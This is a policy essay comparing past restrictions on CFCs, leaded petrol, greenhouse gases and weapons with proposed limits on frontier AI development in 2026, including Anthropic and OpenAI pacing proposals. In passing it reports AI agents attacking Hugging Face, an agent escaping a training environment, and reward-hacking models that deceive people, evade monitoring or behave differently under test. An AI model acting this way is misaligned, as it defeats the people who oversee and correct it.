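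Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that physical inspections could often substitute for the missing technology. But inspectors might then see models and code worth stealing. Coe and Vaynman consider this tension between checking compliance and protecting secrets the main reason arms control is rare. Much of the technical work aims to avoid it by developing devices that can confirm a training run was legal without revealing the model.

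Whistleblowers can expose cheating without any new technology. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a hidden network of tens of thousands of small sites would need so many technicians that its operators could never be sure all of them would stay silent. Biopreparat is a discouraging precedent, because it had thousands of employees and still operated for sixteen years before Pasechnik defected. AI researchers in most countries can travel and change jobs far more easily than Soviet scientists could, but a government running a secret military project could restrict them too.

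No verification method will remove all doubt, so governments would have to decide how much they can tolerate. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgements about acceptable uncertainty. The two sides settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspection. An AI agreement might similarly cover only the largest training runs.

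Detecting violations quickly matters more for AI than it did for CFC-11. Scientists took about five years to report the extra emissions, and the ozone layer could withstand the delay. A forbidden training run might finish in a few months, and closing the data centre afterwards would not remove the model.

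## Whether the precedents hold for economically central technologies

An obvious objection to drawing lessons for AI from these cases is that the owners had little to lose. In premises, it runs as follows:

1. Owners accepted restrictions on technologies that were worth little to them.
2. Frontier AI is worth a great deal to firms and states.
3. Past acceptance is therefore poor evidence that firms and states would accept limits on frontier AI.

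Whether the precedents hold depends largely on what the owners would give up. In 1987, CFCs were worth little to DuPont, even though the refrigeration that relied on them was worth a great deal. An owner who accepts a restriction loses only the difference between what the technology earns without limits and what it earns under them. That difference can be small even for an economically central technology, meaning one on which much of an economy's output, investment or military strength depends.

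### The sums at stake

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at roughly $840 billion a year. The table compares this with the earlier cases.

| Technology | Money at stake | Share of a larger total |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs, late 1980s | DuPont's sales of about $600 million a year | 2 percent of DuPont's revenue |
| Supersonic transport, 1963–1971 | About $800 million of federal money in all | About 0.01 percent of US GDP a year |
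| Biological weapons, 1969 | Research budget of about $20 million a year | 0.025 percent of the US defence budget |
| AI data centres, 2026 | About $840 billion a year | 2.5 percent of US GDP |

Sales, subsidies, budgets and investment measure different things, so only their orders of magnitude are comparable. Even allowing for inflation, spending on data centres is about 500 times DuPont's CFC sales.

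The gap between CFCs and AI is much narrower if one counts the output that depended on CFCs. DuPont put this output at $8 billion a year in the 1970s, about half a percent of American GDP. Furman estimates that the AI boom has raised GDP by 0.6 percent. DuPont's figure overstated the economy's dependence on CFCs, since people kept buying refrigerators and spray cans after CFCs were gone. But legislators could not be sure of that in 1975, and it is easy to overstate a product's economic importance before anyone has tried to do without it.

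### What the economy would lose if the building stopped

Furman used the Federal Reserve's economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which data centre investment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, investment exceeded that trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. He assumed that three-quarters of the extra investment went on imports, which do not add to American output. The extra investment alone had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or $100 billion a year. Rising share prices, which encourage people to spend, brought the total to 0.6 percent.

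If the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. Furman describes this as "nothing resembling a recession", but warns in *What If?* that the model tends to show small effects and handles the financial system poorly.

The Bank of England sees the danger in the financial system. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that it makes trouble in one market more likely to spread to others. According to Bank figures reported in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the largest cloud computing companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, and their debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank thinks these commitments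 could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

A strict limit on new models would probably lower those expectations. Bondholders, banks and pension funds would then have reason to oppose it, whether or not they cared about AI. Hardly anyone outside the chemical industry had a comparable stake in CFCs. Still, markets can absorb some bad news. In one week of November 2026, Nasdaq-listed companies lost more than $4 trillion in value, but the Bank found little effect on broader markets.

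AI's contribution to productivity is harder to find. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the effects on productivity and employment appear small so far, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of productivity, adjusted for how hard people and machines are worked, that grew by only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026. These findings lag behind the technology, because companies take time to reorganise their work and most of the staff paper's analysis dates from June.

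AI investors are paying for much larger gains. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) cites a projection that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. Relative to the economy, that is more than the earlier railway, highway and telecommunications booms. To earn 10 percent a year on that sum, investors would need about $1 trillion in annual profit, before the cost of replacing worn-out chips. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks AI could bring in "literally trillions of dollars per year" (Axios' *Behind the Curtain*). He calls it a "glittering prize" that makes any restraint very difficult.

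The evidence that AI is worth a great deal is therefore stronger for its expected value than for its present output. Those expectations can collapse, and a crash in AI shares might leave developers with less to defend, just as DuPont's CFC business became easier to give up after the aerosol market failed and profits shrank. But a crash might also make governments less willing to impose restrictions that could deepen the losses.

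### Leaded petrol

British slave owners, for example, also lost far more than a few percent of one company's revenue when Britain abolished slavery in the 1830s. Leaded petrol is a closer comparison because it fuelled almost every car in the world.

Petrol can ignite too early in an engine, which causes a damaging "knock". Octane measures a fuel's resistance to this. In the early 1920s General Motors and Standard Oil began promoting tetraethyl lead, a cheap additive that raised octane and allowed more powerful engines. In 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil refinery died and dozens went to hospital (DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol*). Thomas Midgley of General Motors blamed accidents on the "carelessness of the men in handling it" (quoted in the Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline*).

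*The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers 2003) attributes the use of lead to its low cost and to people's ignorance of the danger. The second explanation is generous to the industry. The Harvard physician Alice Hamilton told it in the 1920s that there were thousands of better things to put in petrol, and General Motors held patents on some of them. Refiners had no reason to pay more for these substitutes while lead was legal.

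The lead additive began to lose its market because it ruined catalytic converters, which carmakers planned to fit to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970. The converters were meant to remove other pollutants (carbon monoxide, unburned fuel and nitrogen oxides) from the exhaust. In 1974 the EPA therefore required new cars with converters to use unleaded petrol, and required filling stations to sell it. General Motors had sold its share of the lead additive business in 1962, so it no longer had a stake in the product that would have ruined its converters. Demand for the additive then fell as older cars were scrapped.

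By the early 1980s, these changes and limits on refineries had cut lead levels in American petrol by about 80 percent. The remaining producers argued that regulation was unnecessary because lead was disappearing anyway. Jerome Cole of the Lead Industries Association continued to deny that low-level exposure harmed intelligence.

When the Reagan administration reviewed the limits on lead in petrol in 1981, nearly all refiners wanted them removed. Several large refiners then changed sides because they had already bought the equipment to make high-octane petrol without lead, and they realised that scrapping the rules would help smaller competitors that had not. Loeb, in *Leading the Charge*, adds that refiners were responding to firm public opposition to deregulation. The EPA tightened the rules in 1982.

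Small refineries, which made up about 60 percent of American refineries, had good reason to complain about cost because they typically lacked the processing equipment to replace the lost octane. The EPA let them buy lead rights from refiners that used less than the limit. Under the 1982 standard of 1.1 grams per gallon, a large refiner that made 100 million gallons with 0.6 grams of lead in each could sell the right to use 50 million grams. A small refiner that bought those rights could put 2.1 grams in each of 50 million gallons. Newell and Rogers find that trading and the option to save rights for later cut the cost of the phasedown by hundreds of millions of dollars. Trading also gave the firms with the most to lose more time, much as a side payment would have done.

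The EPA reduced the standard to 0.1 grams in 1986, and a ban followed in 1996. Type Investigations (2000) reports that Americans' average blood lead level fell by more than 75 percent, although propeller aircraft continued to use leaded fuel.

Other countries took much longer. *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), states that most rich countries had prohibited leaded petrol by the 1980s, though the United States did so later. When UNEP began its campaign against leaded petrol in 2002, 117 countries still used it. The campaign had to overcome opposition from local oil dealers and lead producers, and it supported investment in refineries. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021, almost a century after the first sales.

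The history of leaded petrol partly counts against the objection, because petrol was central to the economy and governments still removed a hazard from it over the resistance of established firms. But people could keep using petrol without the lead, which was a cheap ingredient with known replacements, and cars that needed unleaded fuel were on sale before most of the limits took effect.

### Montreal and Kyoto

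Restricting fossil fuels is a harder test, because the carbon dioxide comes from burning the fuel itself. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries agreed to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. The American target was 7 percent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. Developing countries had no limits. Before the negotiations ended, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty of this kind, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

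Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States supported the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol mainly because of their expected costs and benefits for Americans. He uses estimates that were available when the government made its decisions.

| Estimate for the United States | Montreal Protocol, billions of 1985 dollars | Kyoto Protocol, billions of 1990 dollars |
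|---|---|---|
| Cost | 21 | 325 |
| Benefit under the treaty | 3,575 | 12 |
| Benefit if the US had acted alone | 1,373 | 0 |

After adjusting for inflation, Kyoto would have cost Americans about 13 times as much as Montreal, but Montreal's expected benefits to them were about 360 times as large as Kyoto's. Americans expected Montreal to prevent more than five million deaths from skin cancer by 2165, and they would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had done so. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer expected Kyoto to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100.

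These estimates are rough. The EPA may have wanted its treaty to look good, and it gave unusual weight to lives saved in the distant future. But even if it overestimated the benefits a hundredfold, Montreal would still have been worth the cost. Kyoto's estimated cost ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. At the central figure, the benefits would have had to be 27 times as large to cover the cost.

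Sunstein's comparison weakens the objection from value, because a country may accept an expensive restriction if the hazard threatens its own people enough. But Kyoto's benefits were small partly because deeper and wider cuts would have been so expensive, which kept its targets modest and left out developing countries. A national calculation also doesn't show who pays. A chemical company earns nothing from five million avoided deaths, and DuPont's consent still depended on its own profits and on what it feared from regulators.

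Some countries accepted the Kyoto Protocol but did little to implement it. Canada ratified it, but its emissions rose 24 percent from 1990 to 2003, compared with 13 percent in the United States. Magraw (2008), replying to Sunstein, stresses that a far broader set of activities causes climate change than causes ozone loss. Fossil fuels therefore have many more beneficiaries, including drivers, farmers and anyone with a gas boiler.

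The same calculation for AI would depend on the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can estimate with much confidence. Suppose a cap on frontier AI cost the United States $400 billion a year. If it removed a yearly risk of one in a thousand that a tenth of the population would die, it would prevent about 34,000 deaths a year on average. American regulators have valued a prevented death at about $13 million, so the benefit would be around $440 billion, slightly more than the cost. If the risk were one in ten thousand, the benefit would be only about $44 billion, well below the cost, as with Kyoto. Officials in 1987 could estimate skin cancers from measured relationships between ozone, ultraviolet light and disease, but for an AI catastrophe they would have to rely on expert judgements that differ by far more than a factor of ten.

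### Cheaper substitutes since Kyoto

Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries have both fallen in price by about 90 percent since 2010. AI Impacts notes that solar and wind power have followed the usual pattern, in which costs fall as cumulative production grows. Governments helped by subsidising early sales, so policy drove down the cost of substitutes, as it had with CFCs. Britain got about 40 percent of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal power station in 2024. Coal had once powered almost the whole British economy, so a country can evidently give up a technology that was central to it, given several decades and other sources of energy.

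Cheap solar power has done less to win over the owners of fossil fuels, because Chinese manufacturers, not oil and coal companies, make most panels and batteries. These manufacturers are a lobby for restrictions, but the fossil fuel owners still have wells and mines to protect. World emissions from fossil fuels reached another record in 2025.

Making a restriction cheaper does little to change who benefits from it. Orszag and Dinan (2008) made this point about emissions trading in a reply to Sunstein. Trading would make emissions cuts cheaper, but it would not change which countries expect the most damage from warming. A country that expects little damage could still prefer to let others act.

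### Removing the hazard and keeping the service

Separability offers the best reply to the objection. Food stayed cold after CFCs, and cars ran without lead. On this view, the total value of AI matters much less than

cost of a restriction = value of the technology × share of that value lost

If AI were worth $1 trillion a year and a limit on the most capable systems cost 5 percent of that, the loss would be $50 billion a year. That is a much smaller obstacle than losing the full $1 trillion, but still large compared with earlier cases. World sales of CFCs in 1988 were about $7 billion in today's money. A limit on AI would have to preserve more than 99 percent of the $1 trillion to cost that little.

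A limit could preserve most of the value for users. A hospital that uses AI to write up its notes, for example, does not need a system that can outperform a research laboratory. Carollo and colleagues found that many firms have hardly begun to use existing models, so productivity could grow for years without new ones. Data centres would also keep earning money by running permitted models, which would reassure some lenders.

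Developers would do less well than users under a fixed cap. A leading developer can charge more mainly because its newest model is better, and competition drives down the price of older models, particularly once open-weight models can match them. Under a cap, competitors would catch up and prices would fall. Businesses that buy AI might therefore accept a limit that developers would fight. With CFCs, the producer had more reason than its customers to accept restriction, because DuPont expected to sell the replacements while its customers worried about their equipment.

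The case against separability is that the most valuable abilities may also be the most dangerous. Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" whose output could range from text to biological agents and weapons. The skill that would let such a system design a vaccine would also help it design a pathogen. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software is useful to both the bank and a thief. Companies will pay more for an agent that can work for days without supervision, but the lack of supervision also makes it hard to control.

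CFC chemists had an easier problem than AI developers do, because they knew to remove chlorine and could estimate a molecule's effect on ozone before anyone manufactured it. AI developers have identified no equivalent component to remove. They can test models for dangerous abilities, but a model may behave differently in a test than in use, and nobody knows at what level of ability the most serious risks begin.

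Governments could separate some beneficial uses from harmful ones by controlling access. A model good at finding software flaws could go first to the companies that have to repair them, and biology laboratories could use tools that the public cannot. This would keep much of the value while reducing misuse by criminals. It would do little about a system that acts against its own developer, since that danger is present during training and internal use, before anyone else has access.

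A partial restriction may also protect people less from AI than it did from lead or CFCs. AI Impacts points out that the risks of most past technologies grew with how much people built, whereas a single powerful AI system might threaten the whole world. Algeria's delay in banning leaded petrol harmed mainly Algerians, and other countries kept the benefit of their own bans during the 19-year campaign. If one forbidden AI system could cause a global catastrophe, a restriction that covered 99 percent of developers might still fail.

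Most of what people use AI for today can probably be separated from the hazard, but this is much less true of what investors are paying for. If the danger comes mainly from systems well beyond current ones, a limit set soon would sacrifice little present output but a great deal of expected profit. If existing abilities are too dangerous, a limit would have to take away services that people rely on.

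### Military value

Everyone can gain from economic growth at once. A new medicine designed with AI is no less useful to one country because its neighbours have it too. But military strength matters relative to a rival's. If two equally matched rivals both double their forces, neither is safer, but if only one does, the other is left half as strong as its opponent. Governments will therefore still care about falling behind militarily, however rich AI makes everyone.

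An equal limit leaves the balance between the two sides roughly unchanged, so each can accept it without losing much advantage. States have accepted limits even on weapons they valued highly. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the leading naval powers capped their battleships, then the most important warships, and scrapped many that they had built or begun. The United States and Russia later dismantled most of their nuclear warheads.

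The naval and nuclear agreements limited numbers, however. A navy with fewer battleships could still fight, and a few hundred warheads are enough to deter an attack. A cap on AI capability would prevent both sides from acquiring something neither has yet. That might be easier, because nobody has to scrap anything, or harder, because nobody knows what they are giving up. The naval treaty also failed once Japan became dissatisfied with its share. It allowed Britain, the United States and Japan battleships in the ratio 5:5:3, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave.

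A similar dispute over shares would be hard to avoid with AI. Amodei ranks China second to the United States in AI and most likely to overtake it. China would have reason to reject a freeze at present levels because it would preserve the American lead, while a cap that let China catch up would end that lead. Civilian uses make agreement harder, because the same data centres and models serve companies and armed forces, and economic growth pays for weapons.

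Nixon could give up biological weapons because nuclear weapons already deterred the attacks that mattered most. The same reasoning would apply to AI if a nuclear state could remain secure against a rival with better models. It would fail if AI could locate missile submarines or disable the networks that control nuclear forces, since the state with weaker AI might then lose its deterrent. Military planners can't rule this out and are likely to prepare for it.

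Governments would have another reason for restraint if they believed that nobody could control the most capable systems. Like an epidemic, such a system would be a poor weapon because it might harm the country that released it. But officials who trust their own engineers more than their rival's could accept that the danger is real and still conclude they should build the system first.

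## AI developers who ask for limits on themselves

In the second half of 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for limits on how fast, or how far, they could improve their own models. Most rules the companies had previously supported concerned the release of finished models. The new proposals would also restrict training and the use of AI inside the companies, where a system that nobody can control might first do harm.

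### From blocked releases to a speed limit

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* still compared AI models to aircraft. The mandatory tests he proposed that month would cover automated AI research as well as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and the government would be able to block a model that failed. He thought the strongest systems might one day resemble weapons-grade nuclear material and need harsher rules, but that it was too early to write them.

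By September, Amodei wanted companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar motives could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

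OpenAI moved in the same direction. In April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that he expected periods when his company would need to work with governments and other developers to solve safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". Around the middle of the year, OpenAI called for an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder. In September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind*, and on 22 November he proposed that all developers accept common limits. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

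| Proposal | What it would limit | Measure | Who would enforce it | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Release of dangerous models | Outside tests for four dangers | US government | Little, since one national law would be enough |
| Amodei, September | The rate at which models improve | Evaluators' judgement that safeguards have kept up | Each company at first, then governments | Everything except admitting the evaluators |
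| Amodei, November | Use of new models to build their successors, and the overall pace | A waiting period, among others | Congress, through legislation | Rivals' restraint needs the law, and China's needs a separate agreement |
| Pachocki and OpenAI, November | How capable models become | How well a model predicts text, with other measurements | Developers would check each other's safety claims, with no penalty named | Agreement among the leading developers |

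None of these proposals is a call to stop AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, so he expects even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

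### Predicting text as a yardstick

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems, and the training reinforces whatever earned a high score. Pachocki's measure, pretraining loss, covers only the first stage:

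loss = average of −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. Perplexity expresses the same result on another scale:

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gave the next four words in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 4 = 1.04, and its perplexity is about 2.8, as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely words each time. A model that gave each of those words a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

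Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that OpenAI's published scores fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the latest models. Pachocki wants developers to agree on levels they will not pass until they understand their models and have better ways to monitor them, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He did not say where the first limit should be.

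A limit on loss has some advantages. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has kept tracking progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. Unlike a cap on computing power, a limit on loss also holds when researchers find more efficient ways to train. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made a similar argument in a personal comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

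### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praised Pachocki's contribution and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

It misses much of what makes models capable, because reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The table uses Anthropic's figures for four OpenAI models, as given in a Chinese article by 极客慢生活 (2026), *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*. The capability index is Anthropic's own.

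| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) criticises nearly every major AI regulation, including the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations, for the related flaw of assuming that larger pretraining runs are the main source of new abilities.

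According to Lorica, Kaplan replied that developers could also use the time under a limit to find better ways to train models. Their models might then improve suddenly as soon as the companies agreed to raise the limit.

Kaplan also objects that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to seek high scores by any means that work. In research Anthropic published in November 2025, models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. A cap on pretraining might therefore produce models that are less knowledgeable but harder to trust.

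Don't Worry About the Vase raises the more practical difficulty that two companies' scores may not be comparable, because a score depends on the data and on how the developer splits text into pieces.

How much a cap would slow progress is uncertain. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight models with the same perplexity and found that their capabilities still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If leading closed models behaved the same way, an ability that would otherwise arrive in one year would take almost two, which is close to the delay Amodei wants. But Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer fully, and companies under a cap would put more effort into whatever the cap left unrestricted.

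Kaplan's objections apply mainly to a limit based on loss alone, whereas Pachocki had asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would also track what a model can do after all its training and how inclined it is to evade monitoring. They therefore disagree less about the principle than about how much weight to give one number. The harder problem is that a model may behave well because it recognises a test, which makes Kaplan's additional measures less reliable.

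### What the companies have given up

A company gives up almost nothing by calling for limits, so its conduct is better evidence of acceptance than its essays. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". On 30 November the blog Don't Worry About the Vase called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs, and Anthropic did so four days later. Both companies gave up something by publishing, but much less than they would by holding back a model.

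Anthropic has also let six METR employees work in its offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, although Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the aim to public accountability without public disclosure, in which evaluators see confidential information and report their conclusions to the public.

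*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. The last point is the most serious, since Anthropic could send its evaluators home after a bad report, which a bank cannot do with government examiners. Still, an evaluator that publishes its findings can embarrass a company even if it cannot stop a training run, and expelling it would attract attention. Amodei's proposed legislation would make such evaluators compulsory, which would largely answer the objection about revocable access.

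Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building evaluation capacity. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see, how they should report it, or how they should be paid. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's money, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

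Delays are the most direct sacrifice. In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. He also adopted a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Landymore (2026) notes in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei had previously called for 60 days.

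A company that produced three new frontier models a year would wait 42 days a year under the 14-day rule and 180 under the 60-day rule. It would lose less time than that, because its staff could keep working with the older models. The postponed training run is probably the larger loss, though outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic would have been ready in November anyway.

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. In a statement on 30 November, the company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause was a response to a specific failure, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2. A month before the pause, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had tied the pace of its work to better monitoring and security, partly because an upcoming model showed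 signs of reaching the company's highest category of cyber risk.

### Companies that set their own pace

Critics often say that companies worried about their own speed could simply slow down. Landymore makes the point sarcastically, wishing someone could do something about Altman's fears. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on OpenAI's statement, Downes (2026) calls evolving limits "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

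OpenAI replies that a cautious company acting alone would fall behind. This is reasonable, since each company would like the others to hold back while it continues, the same free-riding that can defeat voluntary agreements among polluters. But the reply supports a rule that someone else enforces. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) finds that the statement sets no first limit, names no one to check compliance and specifies no consequence for breaking the rules. Downes is roughly right until someone supplies these.

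Critics can also object that Anthropic was ahead when it asked everyone to slow down. Whether this matters depends on the kind of limit. Suppose a leader scores 100 on a capability index, its rival scores 94, and both improve by 12 points a year, which puts the rival six months behind. If a speed limit holds both to 6 points a year, the rival will need a year to reach the leader's present score, twice as long as before. If governments instead cap the score at 103 without limiting speed, the leader will reach the cap in three months and the rival will draw level with it in nine.

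A speed limit suits the leading company, while a fixed cap suits its competitors. Amodei's proposals lean towards a speed limit and OpenAI's towards a fixed cap, so each set of proposals suits the company behind it. This is weak evidence of self-interest, however, because Amodei also wants dangerous models blocked outright and OpenAI's limits would rise over time. Anthropic's own delay doesn't bind other companies, so it can only shorten Anthropic's lead.

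Amodei believes that a leading company has more power to pull others towards safer practices, but he acknowledges that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. This case for staying in the lead can justify almost any new model, which is a good reason to have outsiders judge when the company should wait.

### The antitrust question

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. If the leading developers agreed not to build better models for a year, each would save the cost of training one and customers would have no better model to switch to, which is what a cartel would want. A safety justification may not protect such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

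Amodei recognised in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The legal risk is greatest when companies agree on how quickly to improve their products, as pacing requires. They have more freedom to slow down individually, to lobby together for a law and, usually, to agree on how to test for a danger.

Congress could solve this by setting the limit itself or by exempting the companies' own agreements from antitrust law. An exemption would let the companies revise their agreement quickly as the technology changed. But it would also let the firms with the most to gain choose a limit that protected their profits, and their customers would find it hard to tell whether the firms were being cautious or colluding. A narrow exemption would reduce this danger if officials had to approve each agreement and it expired after a year or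 two. In its November statement, OpenAI praised competition for giving people choice and preventing concentrations of power, and a broad exemption would put those benefits at risk.

### Governments and China

The American government has so far preferred pledges. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators and to establish safety standards. Altman has argued for more, telling the United Nations Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman had taken his staff through three proposals the industry had discussed. It predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to accept one.

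China matters most to Amodei's last step. He wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. He also welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents, which is useful after an accident but does not limit AI development.

The two parts of Amodei's China policy also conflict. The chip controls preserve an American lead and a speed limit would prolong it, so China would give up its chance to catch up without getting chips in return. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, offered China money and access to trade. Amodei could reply that chips would help China break an agreement it did not mean to keep, which is a serious concern while inspection remains difficult. But if chips are not on offer, China's strongest reason to join would be its own fear of losing control of AI.

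### The historical conditions in late 2026

Two of the six conditions that helped in earlier cases are missing, because frontier AI is worth a great deal to its owners and nobody is offering them compensation. The other four are more promising.

| Condition | Late 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A leader that breaks ranks | Present | Anthropic and OpenAI both ask for limits on frontier development |
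| A credible threat of harsher law | Partial | Lawsuits and state laws, but none of the state laws can stop a training run |
| A substitute that sells | Absent | No general system is as useful and much easier to monitor |
| Unequal losses among firms | Present | Caps and speed limits affect leaders and followers differently |

OpenAI can still count as a defecting leader even though it has not named a limit. DuPont's statement of September 1986 did not name one either, and governments supplied the numbers a year later. The bigger difference is market power. DuPont's customers had to plan for its departure, whereas a company that dislikes Anthropic's slower pace can move its work to another developer's model in days. OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for limits is probably most valuable as testimony, because legislators can no longer assume that only outsiders consider the technology dangerous.

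AI developers face a real threat of harsher law, but neither the state laws already enacted nor the Massachusetts proposal could halt development. State attorneys general secured safety commitments from OpenAI when it restructured, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that these commitments make the company's nonprofit parent accountable for the Hugging Face attack. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging inadequate safeguards. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, which makes federal legislation more likely, although President Trump could veto it.

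Given the dates, this threat can explain only part of the developers' support for limits. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, before the elections and the lawsuit. The export controls that took two of Anthropic's models away from the public in June more plausibly influenced him, because they showed that the government would act without a new law. OpenAI published its statement two weeks after California sued, so legal pressure may have contributed to it, but Pachocki and Altman had been moving toward that position for months.

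A substitute for frontier AI would have to do the same work with less danger. Narrow systems do this for some tasks. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins is useful to a drug company and cannot plan a cyberattack, but the company would still need another system to write its software. The more ambitious substitute is a general model that people can reliably monitor. Developers already monitor their models by reading their written reasoning, but Pachocki's call for a successor to this method suggests that he does not expect it to be enough.

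DuPont also had no substitute refrigerant ready when it came to support restrictions, so the lack of a substitute need not stop developers from accepting limits. A limit could even encourage them to develop one. If developers could train a stronger model only after showing that they could monitor it, the first to succeed would gain an advantage over the rest, and research on monitoring would be profitable. However, DuPont's chemists knew which molecules to try and could estimate that they needed about five years. Nobody can estimate as firmly how long it would take to develop a way to monitor systems more capable than people.

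A limit on training loss would clearly hurt some firms more than others, and not only because some are ahead. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training, and its pretraining has improved sharply since GPT-5.3. A strict limit would now restrict one of OpenAI's recent strengths, so Pachocki's proposal looks more sincere than it would have a year earlier. A limit loose enough to allow OpenAI's next model would not restrict the company for some time, and might never restrict the weaker firms.
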